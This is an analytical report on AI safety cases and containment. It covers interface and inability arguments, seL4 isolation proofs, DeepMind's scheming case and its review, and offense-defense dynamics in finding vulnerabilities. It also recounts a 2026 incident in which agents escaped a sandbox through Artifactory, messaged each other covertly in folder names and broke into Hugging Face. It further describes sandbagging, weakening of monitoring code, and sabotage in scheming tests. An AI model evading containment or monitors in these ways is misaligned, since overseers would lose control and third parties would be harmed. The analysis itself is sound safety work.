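The numbers in the second term are harder to defend. Ord and colleagues use retractions of medical papers as a rough guide to how often arguments fail, and cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They admit we have very little idea how likely disaster is if an argument fails. The 5% and the 50% in the sandbox example are equally uncertain. A developer can still calculate from the acceptable risk how small those numbers would have to be, and ask whether anyone has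 evidence that they are that small.

Adding an independent argument can reduce the second term. The later safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. The first was that the black holes would decay almost at once. The second was that any stable ones would keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. The third was that the survival of dense stars shows that even stable, neutral black holes would not consume the Earth within its natural lifetime.

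If the sandbox's developer had a second argument that also had a 5% chance of being wrong, and the two failed independently, both would fail 0.25% of the time. If the agent still escaped half the time when both failed, the risk of escape by an unlisted route would fall from 2.5% to about 0.13%. But the second argument must not rely on the same list, because two teams that start from the same ten routes will both miss the eleventh.

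## Can a safety case cover paths that nobody has listed?

A developer can try to rule out whole classes of escape path at once instead of relying on the same list. It might show that an agent can affect the outside world only through a few known channels, prove that the software around the agent isolates it, or argue that the agent lacks an ability that every harmful path requires. Any of these arguments can cover a path nobody has thought of, but each needs its own completeness claim.

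### Listing the exits instead of the attacks

An interface is any point where something inside the sandbox can affect something outside it, such as a network cable, a shared folder or a screen that a person reads. An interface argument has two premises, that every escape path passes through a listed interface and that nothing harmful can get through any of these interfaces. If both are true, the developer has blocked every path, including those that use techniques nobody has invented yet. In an attack graph, the interfaces would form a cut.

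A list of interfaces is usually much shorter than a list of attacks, and its length depends on how the developer built the system, not on how inventive the attacker is. Engineers can inspect a machine, trace its cables and remove hardware it doesn't need. The most thorough option is an air gap, in which no cable or radio links the machine to any other. A developer who needs some connection can route all traffic through a single gateway.

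Showing that nothing harmful can get through is harder. Suppose the gateway passes only 16 fixed messages. The developer can think through the effect of each one, but the agent could still send out a 512-bit encryption key in 128 messages, since each carries up to four bits, not counting anything conveyed by timing. An agent that writes software has to send far more. A 10-kilobyte program contains 80,000 bits, so nobody can review every possible program in advance, and someone has to judge each one as it arrives. That requires an account of what makes a program harmful, and that account can be incomplete in the same way as a list of attacks.

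*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI could cause harm through an approved interface. In its example, a coding agent changes how a company's servers route traffic and submits the change with a plausible summary. The change passes the automatic checks, and a colleague approves it. When the load changes in a normal way, the new settings bring down cloud services that payment processors, airlines and hospitals rely on. The developer could have listed every interface correctly and still missed this path, because the agent caused the damage through the channel it was supposed to use.

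### What isolation costs

An isolated agent can't search the web, install software or work on live systems, which are often the reasons for using an agent at all. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this trade-off explicitly. For models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, it recommends a level of security that may include isolating the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It acknowledges that this may have "substantial innovation costs" and stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends a lower level of security, partly because a higher one would probably slow innovation too much. These measures are mainly meant to prevent theft, but Google DeepMind notes that they also protect against a model copying itself out.

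A developer also has to decide what counts as inside the boundary. If hundreds of copies of an agent work across a company, each with access only to what it needs, their combined access may approach a network administrator's. The reviewers call this a risk if the copies can communicate. An interface argument for one copy would then have to treat every channel to the other copies as an exit.

### Exits nobody noticed

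Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio*, used an automated search to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. Some of the circuits it found amplified radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, rather than oscillating on their own. The search had found a radio interface that nobody had listed, although it was not designed to look for connections to the outside world.

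Researchers have found more such paths by deliberately searching for them. In *AIR-FI*, Guri (2020) made a computer without Wi-Fi hardware transmit Wi-Fi signals by controlling the electrical activity of its memory. The signals carried only about 100 bits per second over a few metres, and someone had to be there to receive them. Shielding the room would block this path and many similar ones, so a developer doesn't have to know every way a computer can emit radio waves.

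Mistakes by staff are probably a more common source of unlisted interfaces. In another scenario from the external review, a safety researcher sets up a test sandbox with a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds passwords and sensitive code, sends out some of the passwords and establishes itself on an outside machine. It needs no new technique, because the researcher's configuration gave it access that wasn't in the sandbox's design and so isn't on the interface list. People can also carry software across an air gap. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, is thought to have reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant on a USB drive.

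The completeness claim in an interface argument must therefore cover people, physical effects and later configuration changes. Engineers can check much of this by inspection, but they must repeat the inspection whenever the system changes.

### The seL4 proof

A gateway or sandbox is only as secure as the software that enforces it. Unlike testing, a mathematical proof of that software's security can cover every attack within a stated model.

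The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core program of an operating system, and it controls other programs' access to memory and devices. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves that seL4 can keep programs from passing information to each other without permission. The proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked every step.

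An administrator divides the system into partitions and writes a policy that states which partitions may send information to which. Suppose two possible starting states of the system, *s* and *t*, look the same to a partition *P* and to every partition allowed to send it information, directly or through others. The theorem is that runs from *s* and *t* still look the same to *P* after any number of steps.

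In a sandbox, the agent would have its own partition, with no permission to send anything to *P*. The states *s* and *t* can differ in any way inside the agent's partition, which could hold a different secret or run a different program in each. What is visible from *P* will be the same in both cases, so no program in the agent's partition can send *P* even one bit by any means in the model, and the developer does not have to list the programs an agent might write.

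The kernel's small size made this possible. Linux, which many sandboxes run on, has tens of millions of lines of code. Even with seL4, Murray and colleagues had to restrict how people could use the kernel. It had to switch between partitions on a fixed timetable, even when a partition had nothing to do. Devices could not interrupt the processor when new data arrived, so programs had to keep checking for it. The proof also excluded devices that write directly to memory, such as the graphics processors that run large AI models. A developer could keep the graphics processors on a separate machine and use the verified kernel only for the agent's tools.

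The proof does not cover the administrator's policy. If the policy lets the agent write to a log that another program copies to an office computer, the kernel will correctly allow the write. The developer still needs to argue that the permitted flows are safe, and this argument is much the same as the one about what can pass through a gateway.

### Timing and speculative execution

Murray and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and the kernel's few lines of assembly code worked correctly. Their model also left out how long operations take. They acknowledged that the theorem did not rule out programs communicating through differences in timing.

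Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured such channels on seL4 in *The Last Mile*. One channel used the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. A program can fill part of the cache, wait for another program to run, and then time its own memory accesses to learn what the other program displaced. After about 2,000 hours of measurements, Cock and colleagues concluded that defences that worked well on older processors were weaker on newer ones, and that the newer processors had introduced new channels.

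The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which researchers announced in January 2018, showed how serious the omission could be. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but changes to the cache remain. An attacker can make the processor use secret data in this discarded work, then recover the data by timing memory accesses. On affected processors, Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory.

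The seL4 theorem remained true, since its model had no cache and no early execution. But a safety case that cited the theorem as proof of complete isolation would have been wrong. If the case had instead repeated the theorem's stated limits, reviewers in 2013 would have known that timing was an open class of path, even though nobody could yet have listed Spectre. Proof has this advantage over an ordinary list because it forces people to write down many of their assumptions, though they may still miss some.

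Later work has tried to include timing in the model. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) gave each partition its own part of the shared cache, cleared other shared state when the processor switched partitions, and made every switch take the same time. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) then formally specified what an operating system must do to prevent timing channels. Preventing these channels requires hardware that lets software divide or clear everything that affects timing, so the claim of completeness becomes a claim about the processor's hidden state, which only the manufacturer may be able to check.

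Verified kernels are also becoming easier to build. In *Atmosphere*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one they wrote in the programming language Rust and checked with a largely automatic prover. Easier proofs would let developers verify more of a sandbox, but the guarantee would still depend on how well the formal model matches the machine.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

An inability argument can cover unlisted paths without any barrier around the agent. If every harmful path requires an ability that the agent lacks, the agent can't complete any of them, including those nobody has listed.

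Google DeepMind applied this to scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about one's own deployment. The case has two main premises:

1. To cause severe harm in the deployment, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
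2. The model lacks at least one of them.

It follows that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The first premise is a completeness claim, because a single path that requires only one of the two abilities refutes it. How strong the claim has to be depends on what the tests establish about the model:

| What the tests establish | What must be true of every path to severe harm |
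|---|---|
| The model lacks stealth | It requires stealth |
| The model lacks at least one of the two, but it is unclear which | It requires both |
| The model lacks both | It requires at least one |

As written, DeepMind's case is in the middle row, which needs the strongest claim about paths. The reviewers recommended arguing that the model lacks both abilities, which would move the case to the bottom row. They pointed out that a model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or cause harm openly if people approved of its actions. A model without situational awareness might find everything it needed to know in its prompt.

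DeepMind argued that an AI would need stealth by comparing AI with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people. This argument holds only if the company oversees AI as well as it oversees staff. DeepMind itself noted reasons to doubt that, including how fast AI agents work and how much code they submit for review.

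### The tests and their results

Phuong and colleagues used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent who can work faster by breaking the rules, while another system occasionally checks on it. To score well, the model has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules without getting caught. In one situational awareness test, the model has to write a long answer under a setting that cuts its output short. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own configuration.

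Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the original case, did poorly. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Three months later, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including the one with the output limit. It was inconsistent on the other situational awareness challenges and no better at stealth, so it stayed below the threshold at which DeepMind would investigate further.

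Phuong and colleagues had expected their case to hold for a model's immediate successors over about four months. The jump on three tests in three months shows how quickly one of the case's supports can weaken. Developers also have a commercial reason to build agents that understand their own situation, because such agents are more useful, and doing so weakens the same support.

The argument affected how Google DeepMind interpreted other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. DeepMind replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The same report calls the approach exploratory and does not tie the tests to an explicit rule for accepting risk.

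### The external review

The external review appeared in April 2026. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. They read the case separately, modelled the system, worked out their own paths to harm, looked for defeaters and weighed the test results. They also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

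The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and called the case unusually explicit about its possible defeaters. DeepMind had already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters they listed. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or intended it only as research.

Much of the reviewers' criticism was about scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The safety case also left unclear whether it covered only the model or the whole system around it. The reviewers described a system with eleven components,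 including memory, software tools, monitors and human approvers, and found that the tests covered only one of them, the language model.

The rest of the system may supply abilities the model lacks, which matters for the claim about required abilities. Memory can accumulate facts about the deployment over many sessions. The software that runs the agent can also chain together steps that each look harmless and set off no alarm. A model could therefore fail every stealth test when tested alone and still act stealthily when deployed.

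The reviewers also doubted that the eleven tests were eleven separate pieces of evidence. Nine of them check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would then multiply the odds that the model lacks it by 2,048 (2¹¹), while three would multiply them by only eight. The reviewers gave no such figures because they thought the necessary probabilities were too subjective. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model couldn't do these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.

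The reviewers found that two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support and two gave weak evidence the other way. In a test of covert influence, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. A model might also fail a test on purpose (sandbagging). DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

A safety case about any single model would miss some of the reviewers' own paths. A model might slightly weaken the code that monitors AI systems, for example by adding a rule that skips certain files. The gap would cause no harm until a more capable successor found it, perhaps months later. The first model's safety case could be correct that the model causes no severe harm itself, while the second model's case could rely on monitoring that no longer works. The reviewers rated the plausibility of such paths as low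 to moderate, but rising.

### Do accidents refute a claim about scheming?

The reviewers' most concrete objection to the first premise comes from two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate that this cost the British economy alone up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a faulty change passed the ordinary controls even though nobody was trying to hide it.

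Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike meets their definition of severe harm. If CrowdStrike's oversight was ordinary, this one example refutes DeepMind's general claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The example also counts against the top-level claim, whose wording covers any severe harm from a misaligned model.

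The CrowdStrike incident is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a scheming AI would need stealth, because a scheming agent has an aim to conceal and nobody at CrowdStrike did. But people who review a software update examine the update, not its author's motives, so the same change would have got through if someone had made it on purpose. The agent would still need enough stealth to make the change look ordinary and to keep its aim out of any reasoning that the developer monitors, though perhaps far less than the most skilled human saboteur has. The incident therefore suggests that DeepMind set the required level of stealth too high.

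The accident is weaker evidence against the claim that an AI would need situational awareness to cause a disaster on purpose. Companies release huge numbers of updates and very few cause a disaster, so an agent that wanted to cause one couldn't rely on chance. It would have to know which systems its code would reach and which flaws the tests would miss.

Knight Capital's software did its damage in 45 minutes, so a saboteur with the same plan would not have needed to stay hidden afterwards. An agent corrupting safety research over several months would have to get past many reviews. The accidents are therefore better evidence about sabotage of code than about sabotage of research. A developer could partly address the risk by ensuring that no agent can send an update to millions of machines at once, but that would be an interface argument, not an inability argument.

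### DeepMind's approach after the case

DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review contains no response to its criticisms. DeepMind's revised framework is dated 17 April 2026, ten days before the review, so it can't be a reply to the published version.

The revision does change what happens when the inability argument fails. Google DeepMind now tracks whether a model is stealthy and situationally aware enough that, without further measures, the company can't rule out it significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches that level, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical commentary, calls the definition of this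 level notably vague and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached it.

The framework as a whole still depends on a list of foreseen paths. DeepMind sets its critical thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and finding the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. It then treats a model below every threshold as an acceptable risk. If a path that nobody foresaw requires less ability, a model could be below every threshold and still be able to follow it.

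DeepMind researchers have begun to test whether models would scheme, as well as whether they could. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the system that generated the scenarios was trying to provoke them. In one scenario, where the model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it, removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the rate of sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. The researchers concluded that current models do not appear to be coherently misaligned. Such tests support a trustworthiness argument, but that argument needs its own completeness claim, that the tests cover the situations the model will meet. This claim is hard to support when removing one sentence changes the model's behaviour so much.

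By October 2026, Google DeepMind was also describing safeguards that do not depend on what the model is unable to do. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists AI control, with monitoring and prevention, among the safety measures.

### Which completeness claims are easier to support?

Proof does the most to reduce the need to list attacks, but only for the software and effects in its model. Within those limits, the developer doesn't have to list any attacks. The developer must still check assumptions, most of them written down, about the hardware, the configuration and the permitted flows of information.

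An interface argument is also easier to complete than a full list of attacks when the agent's output is simple and the developer controls the building, the machine and the gateway. In the earlier sandbox example, unlisted paths added a 2.5% risk of escape. Suppose 80% of that risk comes from paths that would still have to pass through a gateway, and the gateway stops 99% of such attempts. The risk from unlisted paths then falls to 2.5% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.5%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from paths that bypass the gateway, so the developer knows where to search next. The advantage is much smaller if the agent writes programs that people will run elsewhere.

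An inability argument is easier to support only when there is a strong independent reason why harm requires the missing ability. For example, an agent that can't write working code can't write a new exploit, whatever route it has in mind. The need for stealth is much less certain, because it depends on how well people and monitors would catch an agent that wasn't stealthy. To show that they would catch it, a developer has to consider the many ways an agent might cause harm under that oversight, which is close to the full list it was trying to avoid. The developer also has to repeat the tests as models improve. If models keep passing situational awareness tests, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, DeepMind's argument will have to rely solely on their inability to act stealthily.

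## Does AI find the gaps first for attackers or for defenders?

As models improve, developers have to repeat tests of what a model can do, and a list of escape paths can also go out of date. Suppose the list omits one flaw, which a team of human attackers would take ten years to find on average. If they are equally likely to find it at any moment, they have a 2.5% chance of finding it during a three-month run. An AI agent that searches a hundred times faster has a 92% chance in the same three months. Even if the list was good enough against the human team, it is not good enough against the agent, although the sandbox is the same.

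If the developer does the same kind of search at the agent's speed for three months before the run and fixes what it finds, the flaw has an 8% chance of surviving. The chance that the agent gets to use the flaw then falls from 92% to about 7.5%.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when both sides put more effort into finding software flaws, it helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They compare this to building a wall along a border, where a similar pattern holds. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker goes through the gap, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful as half of one.

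Their model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that the people who could fix them do not know about. A system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

E[*S*] = *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*.

If there are 100 flaws and both sides find the same number, the results are as follows:

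| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker new ones to use. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that the attacker has fewer left to use. But an attacker who needs only one flaw is almost as well off after the 90th discovery as after the 50th, as the last column shows. In this model, a developer who has promised complete containment benefits from the decline only after finding nearly every flaw.

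Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest, and that each hour of searching is as productive as the last until no flaws remain. They report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. The defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might overlap more in what they find than human searchers do. They also expected automation to favour defenders decisively if it ever let defenders find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

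The model also assumes that the defender invests. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if only the attacker invests, the attacker gains the advantage, regardless of which side would have it if both invested more.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), RAND tried to measure the overlap using a private collection of zero-days. The report distinguishes a flaw's longevity, meaning how long it stays undiscovered and undisclosed, from the collision rate, the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years, and the risk of disclosure in the first 90 days was below 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Outsiders had found about 5.7% of the flaws after a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely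 Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

These figures suggested that an unlisted flaw would probably stay hidden through a short run. They gave less reason for confidence in defensive searches. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued in 2005, as Anderson had earlier, that defenders seldom find the same flaws as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the RAND data supported him, though not conclusively.

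Lawfare noted that the collection was small and possibly unusual. RAND also counted only flaws that became public, but a foreign intelligence service that found one would keep it secret. Motherboard quoted a specialist who said that, in their own experience, the average life was closer to one year.

AI may have made these estimates obsolete. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported the same flaw in PHP, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. If it ran out of its allotted memory while preparing some data, it could later use the unfinished data as if it were complete, which let an attacker run code on the server. On 24 August, another company, Wiz, reported a further way to exploit the flaw. At RAND's rate, the chance that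 someone else would find a particular flaw on a particular day is about one in 6,000.

One coincidence can't establish a new rate of rediscovery. Calif was also auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, so the two searches may have used similar tools. But if rediscovery has become much more common, leaving a known flaw unfixed is more dangerous than it was in 2017, and fixing one is more likely to deprive an attacker of something useful.

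### Who reached the PHP flaws first?

OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell*. The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after the August reports. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Defenders seem to have found the flaws about two months before attackers did, but they still had no fix in place when an attacker tried to exploit them.

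The defenders had a much longer head start, because a PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024 while fixing something else. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash a server, or forcing changes on many outside programmers. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree. It also knew of no practical way to exploit the problem, so it prioritized flaws with a clear impact. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

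This is awkward for an enumeration argument because the team already knew about the flaw. A safety case written in 2024 could have mentioned it and reasonably left it out of the paths that matter. Two years later, AI-assisted researchers showed how to exploit it. A developer therefore has to recheck the weaknesses it has dismissed as well as look for new ones.

A single AI scan is not enough either. The PHP Foundation arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model earlier in 2026, but the foundation credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the full danger.

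News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline the next day, as Greig (2026) describes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Attackers used the flaws, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread campaign. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't answer that question, since the rush to patch and shut down sites may have prevented them.

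In November, after the patch, another flaw reopened the same attack path, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). An attacker could exploit an interruption while PHP was overwriting a user's session data. A safety case that marked the path as blocked in October would have needed correcting within five weeks.

### Can AI reverse the defender's dilemma?

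Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma* (2024) argues that AI offers the best chance of giving defenders a decisive advantage. Software companies can use AI to search their code as they write it and remove flaws before any attacker sees the product. AI can also help fix bugs, and in Google's tests its Gemini model fixed 15% of those that one set of testing tools had found. Google expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because every attacker already has some skill, while many small organisations have no security staff.

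Google acknowledged that success was not assured. Attackers can use the same flaw-finding systems as defenders, and Google warned that the result could be another arms race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats how to tilt the balance towards defence as an open question.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). In November, however, a review of the project by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), attributed 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

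The main objection to Google's claim is that AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, or about one fix for every 22 flaws still waiting. The gap was also widening. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. Two months later, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings but only 15 more fixes.

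Some of those findings are not real flaws. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The PHP team published 15 confirmed flaws between 1 July and 21 October, but also had to check more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Checking such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

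The ledger probably understates how much defenders have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that only the open-source part of the project is visible from outside. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the fix does not appear in the ledger. Large companies with paid engineers may be fixing their flaws much faster than volunteers can.

Slow repair matters because Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats every flaw the defender finds as closed. Suppose instead that the defender fixes only a fraction *q* of its discoveries in time. If both sides find *x* flaws, the attacker can use

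*x*(1 − *qx*/*N*)

of them on average. This stops growing only when *x* reaches *N*/(2*q*), which is more than the total number of flaws whenever *q* is below one half. A defender who fixes less than half of what it finds therefore never reaches the phase in which more searching by both sides helps it. If *q* is 4%, roughly the ledger's current figure, and both sides find all 100 flaws, the attacker can still use 96. The 4% is a snapshot that includes recent reports, so the eventual share should be higher. But Google's prediction depends on how much higher, and how soon.

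### Is a sandbox easier to defend than the internet?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that an overall verdict on which side has the advantage would probably not be very useful. A safety case needs an answer only for one developer and one sandbox, and that developer is better placed than the PHP team in several ways.

Most importantly, the developer can fix every flaw it knows about before it switches the agent on, whereas websites have to keep running while someone repairs PHP. A backlog of repairs then delays the run instead of leaving the sandbox exposed. The developer can also make cruder repairs, such as removing a risky feature, because it doesn't have to worry about breaking other people's software as the PHP team did. It can change its own copy of an open-source program without waiting for the maintainers, and then has to update only a few machines,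 not millions of servers that belong to other people.

The developer also decides how long the agent runs, so the developer can search for longer than the agent will. In the example at the start of this section, if the developer searched for six months at the agent's speed, there would be a 0.7% chance of missing the flaw. The chance that the agent finds it during the three-month run would then be about 0.6%, compared with 92% if nobody had searched beforehand.

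That result depends on having a searcher as good as the agent. If the developer's tools are ten times slower, six months of searching leaves the agent a 56% chance of finding and using the flaw. If the agent is a new model that finds flaws better than any earlier one, it may be the only searcher good enough. The developer would then have to run it before finishing the search meant to make running it safe. The developer could have the model read the sandbox's code in a more restricted setting, with no tools, but a model that would try to escape might not report the flaw it would use.

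The developer may also be unable to search everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe's later phase requires the defender to cover every point of attack, and they doubt this is possible in some conflicts. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of defensive missiles, for example, because the missiles would get in each other's way. A developer might be able to search all of a small gateway, but could hardly do the same for a sandbox that runs on Linux and commercial virtual-machine software. Updates to that software can also add new flaws. The developer can freeze the software during a run, but it will then miss fixes for flaws that other people discover. Searching the code also won't reveal that a colleague is willing to run the agent's program somewhere else.

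A developer that delays its own agents may also fall behind its competitors. To bring the risk in the example down to one in ten million, it would have to search for about 19 months at the agent's speed. It would also need to show that the chance of its search method being unable to detect the flaw at all was less than one in nine million.

Much of this advantage disappears once a model is available to the public. People who want to misuse it can start looking for gaps in its safeguards before the developer has finished looking, and they can use other companies' models to help. The developer can still repair safeguards on its own servers quickly.

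## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

OpenAI had most of the advantages of a developer defending its own system when its agents got out of a sandbox in July 2026. The agents still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed their own failures, which had quite different causes.

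### From a missing file to a break-in

For many tasks, the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. To install software, they used an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial program that fetches software packages from the internet and stores them. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes what they did with it over ten weeks.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not get a file its task required, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately but had given them a shared Artifactory login, so they could read and answer each other's notes without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May, partly with the help of these notes, agents had found a way to make Artifactory contact the internet for them. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet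 access, but both continued.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The test measures how well a model can break into software to retrieve a hidden answer, so OpenAI had switched off some safeguards that would normally stop it from trying. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents kept using Artifactory heavily for another week, until it crashed late on 4 July.

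Responders investigating the crash on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login from new work and blocked the flawed routes it knew about. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

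Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service. Later that day they started a new message board, writing in folder names instead of files. This was the kind of leak Lampson described, through something that nobody had designed to carry messages. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

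The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed logins with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

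Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents and said that the company did not know which model was behind them and had told law enforcement. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used a freely downloadable model instead.

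OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because agents were also attacking its own network. On 19 July its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the two attacks. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

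| Date | What the agents did | Had OpenAI foreseen it? | Did a control fail? | Did anyone notice? | Did a response follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
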